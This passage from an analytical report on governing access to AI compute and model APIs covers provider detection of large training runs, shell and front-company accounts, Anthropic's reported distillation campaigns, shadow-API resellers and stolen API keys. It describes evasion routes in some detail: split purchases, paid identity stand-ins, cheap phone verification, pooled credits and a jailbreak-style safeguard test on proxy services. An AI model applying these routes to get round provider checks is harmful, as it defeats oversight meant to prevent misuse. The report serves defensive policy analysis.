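The first job runs for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, so each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.78 million, or about 2.6 × 10²¹, operations. Multiplying by 400 gives the figure in the table. The bill shows 879,360 accelerator-hours, which cost about $2.6 million at $3 an hour. The total number of operations is still only about 5% of the outside estimate for training GPT-4.

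The total also depends heavily on the utilisation figure. Chips often wait for data from memory when generating text, so they may run well below 34% of peak speed. At 17%, the first job would count for half as much, even though the customer had the same 400 GPUs.

From the first hour, a provider's records show how many GPUs a customer is running at once, so this number doesn't have to be estimated. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, partly to catch customers who train a model in stages at different providers. Each provider would see only part of the run, but the rate could still be high enough to attract attention.

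### Sharing records between sellers

Both measures fail if a customer buys from enough sellers at once. If the buyer of 400 GPUs rented 50 from each of eight companies, each would see a customer spending about $108,000 a month, which is valuable but not alarming, and would calculate an eighth of the true total.

Splitting a training run leaves some evidence, because the parts have to exchange results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that providers might detect this from how much data a group of machines sends and which addresses it contacts, though this would be difficult unless providers shared information. Running separate copies of a finished model may leave no such evidence.

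Egan and Heim suggest a way for providers to share information about buyers who split their purchases. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform similar to one that US banks use under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. That section lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its conditions. Cloud companies are not financial institutions, so they would need separate legal protection.

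Such a protection matters because the sellers are competitors, and a shared list of large customers and their purchases could help them divide up the market or keep prices high, which competition law exists to prevent. Sellers would probably be safer reporting to a government agency or an independent body that adds up each customer's purchases and tells them only about the cases that need attention. Under the audits Avellar and Grunewald propose, providers would report each customer's total to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. These reports would focus on customers above a threshold in high-risk places, but an agency could use similar reports to find split orders.

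Privacy is a harder problem. According to their privacy policies, cloud companies already exchange customer information with other firms to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. A system that caught split orders would also need the records of customers who pay their bills and have broken no rules, because each part of a split order looks innocent on its own.

Sellers also need a way to recognise the same buyer in each other's records. If eight accounts belong to eight companies, their totals stay separate unless somebody knows that the companies have the same owner. The platform would work much better if sellers had already checked who the beneficial owners of their customers are, but few seem to do this for ordinary accounts.

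### How long detection takes

In the account-cost model, a buyer gains from every extra day an account stays open. With 400 GPUs, she gets another 9,600 GPU-hours each day.

| Method or case | Time |
|---|---|
| Classifying a GPU's work from its own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 5 to 30 seconds |
| Detecting undisguised training from facility power, in simulation (Kimpson and colleagues) | 5 minutes |
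| Detecting at least 87% of runs with the strongest disguise, in simulation (Kimpson and colleagues) | 1 day |
| Theft of METR's API credits | Noticed after 3 weeks |
| Proposed reports on customers' computing (Avellar and Grunewald) | Up to 6 months, plus time to review them |

Collecting enough readings takes very little time compared with deciding that something is wrong and acting on it. A buyer who needed 90 days of computing could finish before a twice-yearly report reached the agency.

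METR's case may have been relatively easy to detect, because the owner of a stolen key has a strong reason to complain. A shell account that pays its bills on time leaves nobody with an unexpected charge, so it could plausibly last longer. One theft is too little evidence to estimate how long such accounts usually last.

Late detection also makes investigation harder, because abuse logs expire. According to Ansari, Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for some models with sensitive uses, which is longer than OpenAI keeps them. A seller that becomes suspicious in the fourth month may have billing records for the whole period but prompts for only the most recent part.

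The number of accounts that a seller closes would not show how well its screening works, and even the median lifetime of bad accounts could mislead. Suppose a seller closes 90% of bad accounts after one day and the other 10% after 90 days. The median lifetime is one day, but the mean is 9.9 days. If all the accounts use capacity at the same rate, the 10% that last 90 days account for 91% of the total use. Closing the other 90% within an hour instead of a day would reduce the total by less than a tenth. Much more useful measures would be how many tokens or GPU-hours bad accounts used before closure and how much of that came from the longest-lived ones.

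### The cost of false alarms

A seller that acts on weaker evidence can close bad accounts sooner but will also close more honest ones. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would probably set a higher threshold to avoid bothering legitimate customers. The higher threshold makes commercial sense because the company loses revenue when it turns away an honest customer, while other people bear most of the harm from a dangerous one it misses.

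As with identity fraud, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 customers are secretly training models. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, their classifier would catch 99 and wrongly flag 303 others, so about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

False alarms add up with repeated testing. A day has 288 five-minute recordings, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording, a lawful facility would set off nearly three alarms a day. To reduce this, Kimpson and colleagues combine a day's recordings into one test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even then, a facility tested every day for a year would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

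The errors probably fall on the same customers repeatedly. Kimpson and colleagues found that lawful work with a regular rhythm, including inference that runs in a steady cycle, can look like training. A company with such a workload might trigger the alarm every day, while most others never would. New hardware causes problems too. Rahman and Tajdari found that classifiers built with data from one type of GPU sometimes did badly on another, though combining data from eight types gave at least 99.4% accuracy on the ninth. They also chose and ran all the workloads themselves, so a live cloud service would probably produce some unexpected results.

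Wrongly closing an account can do serious damage. A company that uses a model API may lose its whole product until someone reads its appeal, and a customer who rents machines may lose days of unfinished work. Appeals are harder for renters because the seller has no record of what was running, so an innocent customer may have to prove what it was by showing code or data that the seller had promised not to look at. Heim and colleagues hope that secure areas on newer chips will let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested this in practice. If sellers shared their suspicions, one company's mistake could also shut a customer out of several others.

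Sellers can restrict a suspicious account while they investigate it, without closing it. Heim and colleagues suggest reducing the customer's computing power or limiting certain work, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. Anthropic similarly asks some flagged users for identification instead of banning them. Reducing computing power works particularly well when the worry is about capacity. A seller that cut a suspicious account from 400 GPUs to 16 would immediately remove 96% of its capacity, and an honest customer could keep a slower service running until the seller had reviewed the case.

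## Shell accounts

A shell account is opened under an identity that is invented, borrowed, or a front for someone else. Shell accounts weaken usage limits, because cutting a suspicious account from 400 GPUs to 16 achieves little if its owner has thirty others. The largest published figures on shell accounts come from Anthropic, which accuses several Chinese AI companies of using thousands of them. Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, so it helps to compare them with research on shell companies and fake social media accounts.

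### Invented, borrowed and front customers

An invented customer's details match no real person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher outside the US who used its Claude models for work on bird flu. The researcher signed up through a privacy-focused email service with an auto-generated username, connected through rented American servers, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

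A borrowed customer is a real person who lets someone else use their identity, often for money. The documents and face are genuine, but another person uses the account. In identity theft, by contrast, a thief with a stolen passport still has to pass the selfie check.

A front is a real, registered company that holds an account for somebody else. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese AI company MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and does not disclose who owns it. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect users' exchanges for training. That is plausible, but a company might also hide its ownership because Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese firms.

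| Check at sign-up | Invented customer | Borrowed identity | Front company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address and a few dollars | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Payment card | Needs a stolen, prepaid or virtual card | Passes with the person's own card | Passes |
| Document and selfie | Needs a good forgery | Passes | Passes, if a director takes part |
| Company registration number | Fails | Fails, unless the person registers a company | Passes |
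| One verified organisation per person | Needs a new forgery each time | Needs a new person each time | Needs a new person each time |
| Names of beneficial owners | Fails | Passes, if the person claims to be the owner | Fails only if the seller finds out that the answer is false |

Stricter checks mostly get rid of invented customers. Only questions about ownership, which sellers rarely ask, can expose a front.

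### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting access anyway. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. Anthropic alleged that the developers did this for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from distilling Claude.

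| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The companies bought access through commercial proxy services, which resell it to people the developers won't serve. According to Anthropic, one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these accounts are also among the 24,000 in its total, so adding the two numbers could count some accounts twice.

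On average, each of the 24,000 accounts handled about 670 exchanges:

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670

The number of exchanges per account differed widely between the companies. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The other two companies made roughly 13 million exchanges through at least 23,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 600 each.

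Neither figure would bring an account close to a usage limit. Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges, but if they averaged 10,000 tokens, which is long for a single question but short for an extended coding session, an account with 670 exchanges would use 6.7 million tokens in total. At the illustrative $2 per million tokens, that is about $13 of output, while Anthropic's lowest standard tier today has a monthly spending cap of $500. A seller could cut that cap by 90% without affecting the average account.

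Under the same assumption, all 16 million exchanges would come to $320,000 of output. At the $50 per account assumed in the account-cost model, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, almost four times as much as the output. Paying that much would make little sense, so either the accounts cost much less than $50 or the proxy services spread the cost over many other customers. Anthropic's description of mixed traffic supports the second explanation, but both could be true.

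### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Anthropic had to show that many accounts belonged together and then find out who was behind them. DeepSeek's accounts could be linked because they shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot's were harder to group because they were of several types. The prompts were also evidence. Anthropic saw variations of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own, tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

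Anthropic attributed the campaigns to specific companies based on IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. It claims high confidence in all three attributions and says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

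These methods worked partly because the buyers were large organisations with staff, products and release dates. An anonymous individual with a hundred accounts would have no public product plan to compare with her traffic. Anthropic might still group her accounts and close them all, but learning her name would be much harder.

### What Anthropic changed

In February, Anthropic announced tighter verification for accounts held by students, security researchers and start-ups, the account types it said were the most common routes for false accounts. It also built tools to detect coordinated accounts and began sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

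By September, Anthropic was also trying to identify the organisation behind each group of proxy accounts instead of banning the accounts one at a time. It used its identity checks on accounts suspected of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and banned those that failed to verify.

Other changes made each account less useful for training a model. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes copied transcripts worse training data. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic said in October that early results showed its safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. That figure is the company's own and covers only distillation. The changes have very little effect on a buyer who wants Claude's answers for other purposes, such as writing software.

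### Later figures

The alleged campaigns grew after February. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports. In September, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from May to July, to Moonshot more than 23 million over the same three months, and to DeepSeek over 12.1 million in 14 days of July.

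The two sets of Alibaba figures overlap, so they allow a rough estimate of traffic after the letter. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place in May or later, at least 122 million came between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day during the period in the letter. Anthropic's exposure of the campaign therefore doesn't seem to have slowed it. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic could have since discovered earlier traffic that it missed when it wrote the letter.

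Anthropic gives enough detail about a few campaigns to work out how busy each account was.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, as in the June letter | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
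| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |

Zhipu's figure covers only one processing pipeline. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days, so its accounts may have been about four times as busy as the figure suggests. Even so, the busiest accounts in the table handled over a hundred times as many exchanges as the quietest. A limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts, which made six requests a day, would stop an ordinary person from holding a conversation.

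A mass ban can achieve little. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts that relied on disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies were apparently sharing suppliers. Closing one supplier's accounts could therefore hurt all of them at once.

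Some people use false accounts for purposes other than distillation. Anthropic banned what it called a fleet of throwaway organisations behind a network of dating apps. The network's operator used Claude to impersonate people looking for a partner, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

### What the accused companies answered

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory making similar accusations against six Chinese companies. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) did not immediately respond to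 AP, according to its *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, and accused Washington of double standards because American companies also distil other firms' models. This is a fair point about distillation, but the reply, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), does not mention false accounts. A company could think distillation is legitimate and still have lied about its identity to do it.

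### What nobody outside has verified

Only Anthropic can see its account records, and it has not published data that would let outsiders recount the accounts or test the attributions. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic did not name the partners it says corroborated the attributions. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports strict controls on chip exports to China. It argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for those controls. When US officials made similar claims in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, researchers objected that the claims lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

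Other developers have made similar complaints. In February, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. These reports make it more likely that the general pattern is real, though they give no comparable count of accounts. The joint advisory also accuses Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, and these accounts may not look false. The agencies may have had their own evidence or may have relied on what the developers told them.

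If somebody ran 20,000 false accounts at once, the sign-up checks failed on a large scale, whether or not Anthropic named the right companies. Anthropic is well placed to know that accounts shared payment cards and acted together, but it has less direct knowledge of who directed them. Its count of false accounts is therefore probably more reliable than its list of culprits, although "fraudulent" is its own label and might include some customers who only hid their location.

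Identifying the company behind the accounts may also be of little use. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the February accusations. According to VentureBeat, copyright law probably offers little help because it is unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's output. A breach-of-contract claim would be more straightforward, but Anthropic would have to enforce it abroad against companies that signed up under other names.

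### An experiment with shell companies

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) tested how easily someone can buy a company that hides its owner. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up companies, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that sell companies, in 182 countries. International standards require these firms to establish who their customers really are. The researchers varied the emails at random, so some appeared to come from low-risk customers and others from customers whose profile suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

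Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. At those rates, a buyer would need about two replies on average to find a firm that did not ask for proper identification, and four or five to find one that asked for no documents.

Firms in tax havens and poorer countries followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, the reverse of what many people would expect. Kenya was the only country where it was easier to get an untraceable company than in the United States. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Firms asked for certified documents much less often when the supposed customer offered to pay extra to avoid the rules.

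The same risk applies to computing power, since an untraceable company can open an account. A registration number is weak proof of who a customer is, because it shows only that the company exists, and the firm that registered it may never have asked for a passport. The fieldwork is more than ten years old, but American law has not become much stricter. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new requirement to report their owners.

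The comparison is weaker in other ways. The researchers measured what firms were willing to offer by email, but did not buy thousands of companies. A firm that sells a company may never deal with the buyer again, whereas a cloud provider serves its customer every day and can stop at any time. Registering a company also costs money and leaves a record, so it suits a buyer who needs a few large accounts much better than one who needs 20,000 small ones.

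The buyer in the account-cost model would need only 13 accounts in the top spending tier. If she set up a front company for each at an assumed cost of $2,000, they would add $26,000, or 1%, to her $2.6 million token bill.

### What false accounts cost

The best price data on cheap accounts sold in large numbers come from social media and messaging apps. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks the price of passing text-message verification on more than 500 platforms. The average price varied with the phone number's country: $0.08 for Russia, $0.10 for the UK, $0.26 for the US, $3.24 for Australia and $4.93 for Japan.

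At the American price, 24,000 checks would cost about $6,200. This gives some support to the idea that the accounts in Anthropic's February report cost much less than $50 each. But the index covers only part of the cost of an account. Someone opening accounts with a model developer also needs a working payment method for each and may need some starting credit. The index also omits the price of a document-and-selfie check, the kind most relevant to verified access.

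The researchers partly attribute the high prices of false accounts in Japan and Australia to stricter rules on buying SIM cards. If they are right, identity rules can raise the price tenfold or more. But if a platform accepts phone numbers from any country, buyers can avoid the higher price by using the cheapest numbers.

Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts on the black market and studied another 300,000 that Google had disabled. Sellers used free internet phone numbers, as well as short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia that the researchers suspected came from people paid to verify accounts. Prices across the market fell by 30–40% and stayed low until Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most.

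### Renting restricted chips through another company

GPU rental companies deal with fewer accounts than model API providers, but each account can be worth far more. Most documented cases involve Chinese organisations that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips because of US export controls.

In August 2024 Reuters reported, based on more than 50 public Chinese tender documents, that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named AWS as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips. At $3 an hour, that would rent one H100 for just over a year.

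These buyers had published their tenders openly, and remote access was generally lawful under the US government's reading of the export rules at the time. But an intermediary can still leave the provider with the wrong name in its records, even when nobody intends to deceive it.

A case that The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 comes closer to a real front company. Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of data to Malaysia to train AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Their company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. As scrutiny in Singapore increased, the data centre asked it to rent through a local company, so it registered one in Malaysia with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as the parent. If each server held eight H100s, the company was renting about 2,400 chips, more than three times the threshold in the November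 2026 remote-access rule.

The data centre appears to have known who its customer was, so it would have learned nothing new from a stricter identity check. The new company mainly changed what the paperwork showed to others, such as chip suppliers and governments. Identity checks depend on the seller wanting to know who the customer is, and a data centre that earns millions from one tenant may prefer not to know.

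### Higher prices or paid stand-ins

Stricter checks could make false accounts more expensive, or they could lead suppliers to pay real people instead of inventing customers. No one has published a series of prices for false accounts at Anthropic or OpenAI from before and after the companies introduced document checks, so nobody can measure which happened.

According to an unconfirmed, second-hand account of the resale trade, when Anthropic began asking for documents in April 2026, some resellers went to poorer countries and paid people a few dollars each for a photo and an identity document. The account includes no figures other than the price. It is consistent with Google's experience with suspected paid verifiers, but that does not confirm it.

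Anthropic's later figures don't settle the question either. Large networks of accounts were still running in July, three months after Anthropic began checking documents. But it asked only a small share of users for documents, so most of those accounts may never have been checked.

Having to pay stand-ins might be a real obstacle for large networks even if each one costs little. A network with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 willing people if every account required a different face. Recruiting them is much slower than buying phone numbers, and any of them could expose the network. Sellers would also have many more chances to notice suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of new customers from one small town starting to write code at the same hour.

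A buyer who needs 13 large accounts has a much easier task, because she could pay 13 people $1,000 each and add only 0.5% to her token bill. A rule of one account per person would work against her only with a much lower spending cap.

Stand-ins also leave the account without an accountable owner. The seller would have verified the name and genuine passport of someone who was paid a few dollars, may not know what the account was for, and probably could not pay for any harm done through it.

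## Resellers and stolen keys

Even without a paid stand-in, the user may not be the customer the seller checked. A company may pass on its access, with the developer's permission or against its rules, and a thief may use an honest customer's key.

### Who could identify the user

Some resellers, including routing platforms such as OpenRouter and large cloud companies, sell access to models by agreement with the developer. Microsoft's Azure sells OpenAI's models, and Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's. Users need an account with the reseller, which decides how thoroughly to check them.

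Unauthorised proxy services pool accounts, send their customers' requests through them and return the answers. Anthropic says Chinese AI companies used such services, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". According to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, customers pay with WeChat or Alipay and don't need a VPN or a foreign bank card.

Customers can also lend out their access. In *Building VMCO*, Zakharov announced a marketplace where people contribute their API keys and earn credits when others use them. The key owner consents, but the developer's records still identify the owner instead of the person using the key.

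| Route | Whose account sends the request | Who could identify the user | What obliges them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that sells a developer's model | The user's account with the cloud company | The cloud company | Its contract with the developer, and any local law |
| Routing platform | Usually the platform's | The platform | The same |
| Unauthorised proxy | One from a pool | The operator | Very little, since the developer's terms forbid the service altogether |
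| Lent key | The lender's | The marketplace, if there is one | Very little |
| Stolen key | The victim's | Perhaps only the thief | Nothing |

US law seems to add little to these contracts. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have applied its identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud products, but it apparently never took effect and probably did not cover model APIs. India's directions cover companies that host servers, so they may not cover a platform that only forwards requests to another company's model.

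Contracts often make resellers responsible for their users without requiring them to know who those users are. OpenAI does this with customers whose prompts it agrees not to log. That responsibility gives a company a reason to identify its users, but the company may decide the risk is small enough to ignore.

### The audit of 17 unofficial services

The most careful study of unauthorised resale is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It examines whether unofficial services, described as shadow APIs, provide the models they advertise. The study includes only services that sell access through their own credentials, get round the developer's regional restrictions and do not disclose where they send requests, which excludes OpenRouter and Azure.

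The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two leading AI conferences in 2024. The code for 92 of them called a commercial language model, and 21 of those 92 called at least one unofficial service. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same service addresses, and repeated the search with each new address until they found no more. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official APIs are not available.

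The 21 out of 92 is probably a better guide to how common the practice was than the 187, because the second search looked specifically for papers that used these services. Even so, it describes academics who published their code in 2024, and people with something to hide would not publish theirs.

Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Eleven used the same open-source software, or a version of it, to distribute requests among a pool of keys and bill customers. The software is legitimate, and a company can use it to manage its own accounts.

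### How often the services delivered another model

Zhang and colleagues bought access to three popular services and tested eight models on each, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model. They sent the same questions to the official APIs for comparison.

The main test was fingerprinting. Models word their answers differently, so a program can send a model a fixed set of questions and find the closest match in a library of known models. For 11 of the 24 combinations, the closest match was not the advertised model.

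| Model advertised | Closest match | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the long reasoning | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of the same model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, its successor | 2 |
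| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-5, their larger siblings | 2 |

The first four rows are what one would expect from a seller cutting costs. The last row is odd, since a seller would normally lose money by delivering a larger model than the customer paid for. The test may have confused closely related models, or the service may have sent requests to whichever model was available.

A match is evidence that a service swapped the model, but not proof. On six set-ups whose true model the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce less than one false alarm on average, so the test is very unlikely to have been wrong about all 11 it flagged, though it may have been wrong about some. The two services whose GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below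 the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, and a model that small would be unlikely to come so close.

A second test checked whether a service's answers could have come from the same distribution as the official ones. They differed detectably in 40 of 66 comparisons. This test detects changes well but can't identify what changed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test but had the largest drop in quality. It answered 84% of questions from a medical exam correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. The three services lost almost exactly the same amount, perhaps because they share a supplier or all handle some setting differently from Google.

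The services also did not offer a reliable way around a model's safeguards. When the researchers sent harmful requests disguised in various ways, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers through all three services than through Google. GPT-5-mini's answers were sometimes more harmful and sometimes less.

Paying more did not help either. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and charged the official price for GPT-5. Another charged 9% more than the official price for a model sold as GPT-4o-mini that looked like Qwen. Across the 24 combinations, price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost, though with so few cases only a strong relationship would have shown up.

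Four of the 17 services closed between September 2025, when testing began, and the paper's completion, apparently around April 2026. If services continued to close at that pace, a buyer with a 90-day project would have roughly a one in ten chance of losing her supplier before the project ended. Response times were also erratic. In about a third of the comparisons, they varied more than twice as much as on the official API. An academic can tolerate this, but someone running a large operation that needs a steady supply of a particular model would be taking a considerable risk.

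### Prices and size of the proxy market

The services in the CISPA audit were not especially cheap, perhaps because their academic customers mainly wanted access from China. Other proxies compete on price. ChinaTalk found that people in China could usually buy Claude tokens for 10% of the official price.

Matt Lenhard investigated the market in July 2026, drawing mainly on a Chinese-language forum thread. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, sums up the main sources of cheap supply as free trials, unprotected customer-service chatbots, stolen cards and payments that the buyer later reverses. Extracts posted by skybrian, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, include a price. A comparison site listed $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. That is less than 2% of the official price.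 (Lenhard's own figure of 13 cents of usage per dollar seems to be a slip, since 425 divided by 3,333 gives 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit.)

*Free tokens for sale*, an August 2026 study by Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, found more than half a dozen English-language resellers advertised on forums and messaging apps. One, Poison Claude, said it charged 5–15% of the official price per token. It said it opened cloud accounts to collect a $100 welcome credit from Amazon, pooled the accounts and sent customers' requests through them. Another, Ecomagent, said it relied on credits for start-ups, which are much larger. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers between $25,000 and $100,000.

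Most of these figures are what operators say about themselves, and operators have customers to attract.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 70–90% off subscriptions | Advertisements that Okta read | Asking prices |
| 5–15% of the official token price | Poison Claude's website | An asking price |
| 425 yuan for $3,333 of credit | A price-comparison site, through Lenhard | An asking price |
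| Supply from welcome and start-up credits | The operators' own explanations | Plausible, and Okta thinks false sign-ups are the probable source of the Amazon credits |
| 881 users, 872 of them active | A status page that Poison Claude left open by mistake | The operator's internal count |
| Under 1,000 users at Ecomagent | The same kind of mistake | The operator's internal count |
| 3.6 million visits a month to the ten busiest proxies | Lenhard's tracking | Interest in the websites, but not how many people bought anything |

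The two internal counts are the best evidence here because the operators did not mean to publish them. But it is unusual for 99% of a service's users to be active, so "active" may only mean that the operator has not closed the account. Ecomagent's documentation indicated that its Claude models came from Google's cloud, but Okta's test of the service found no trace of this.

The counts suggest small businesses. If Poison Claude's 872 users each used $100 of output a month at official prices, the service would need 872 new welcome credits every month and would supply about $87,000 of output. The buyer in the account-cost model uses about $864,000 a month, roughly as much as ten services of that size would supply, or 8,640 welcome credits. Start-up credits would last longer, but at her rate of $1,200 an hour, the largest from Google would run out in 12 days and the largest from Anthropic in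 three and a half.

The big Chinese proxies probably have much more capacity. Lenhard found a mature market with comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a daily lottery for API keys. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, says transfer stations can make tens of millions of API calls a day. A service that size could probably handle one large customer's usage.

Okta also reports that an AI video company with a free trial recorded over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from only 251 internet addresses. Okta's study dates these to between June 2023 and July 2026, or about 93 a day. Its summary, Kirk (2026), *Inside the underground market for AI access*, says they happened within one month of 2026, which would be about 3,500 a day. The longer period looks like a typing error for a single month, but only Okta can confirm this. Many of the addresses and email accounts pointed to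 China, though fraudsters elsewhere also took part. One seller offered Okta a ready-made account at the video company for $40, but the offer was a scam.

### Stolen keys

Buying access at full price and reselling it at a 90% discount loses money, so a proxy operator who runs out of free credits needs another source. Unit 42 says many operators turn to stolen keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and in most systems anyone who has the string can use the account. Criminals find keys that people have left in published code, or steal them with malware and phishing.

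Unit 42 has responded to cases in which a stolen key was in use at a transfer station within minutes of being exposed. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim discovered and stopped the theft. In some of these cases, Unit 42 traced huge numbers of requests to servers running the same proxy software that Zhang and colleagues found in most of the 17 services they examined.

| Victim | Usage charged or consumed | Time | Average per hour |
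|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 of free credits | 3 weeks | $1,190 |
| Small developer in Mexico, February 2026 | $82,314 | About 2 days | $1,700 |
| Software architect, April 2026 | $25,000 | Not published | Unknown |
| Client of Unit 42 | Nearly $1 million | Not published | Unknown |

The Mexican firm usually spent about $180 a month, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The thief ran up charges at the rate it would cost to rent 570 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour. A single ordinary key therefore gave a stranger more capacity than the buyer in the account-cost model would need 20 accounts to get. These cases made the news because of their size, so most thefts are presumably smaller.

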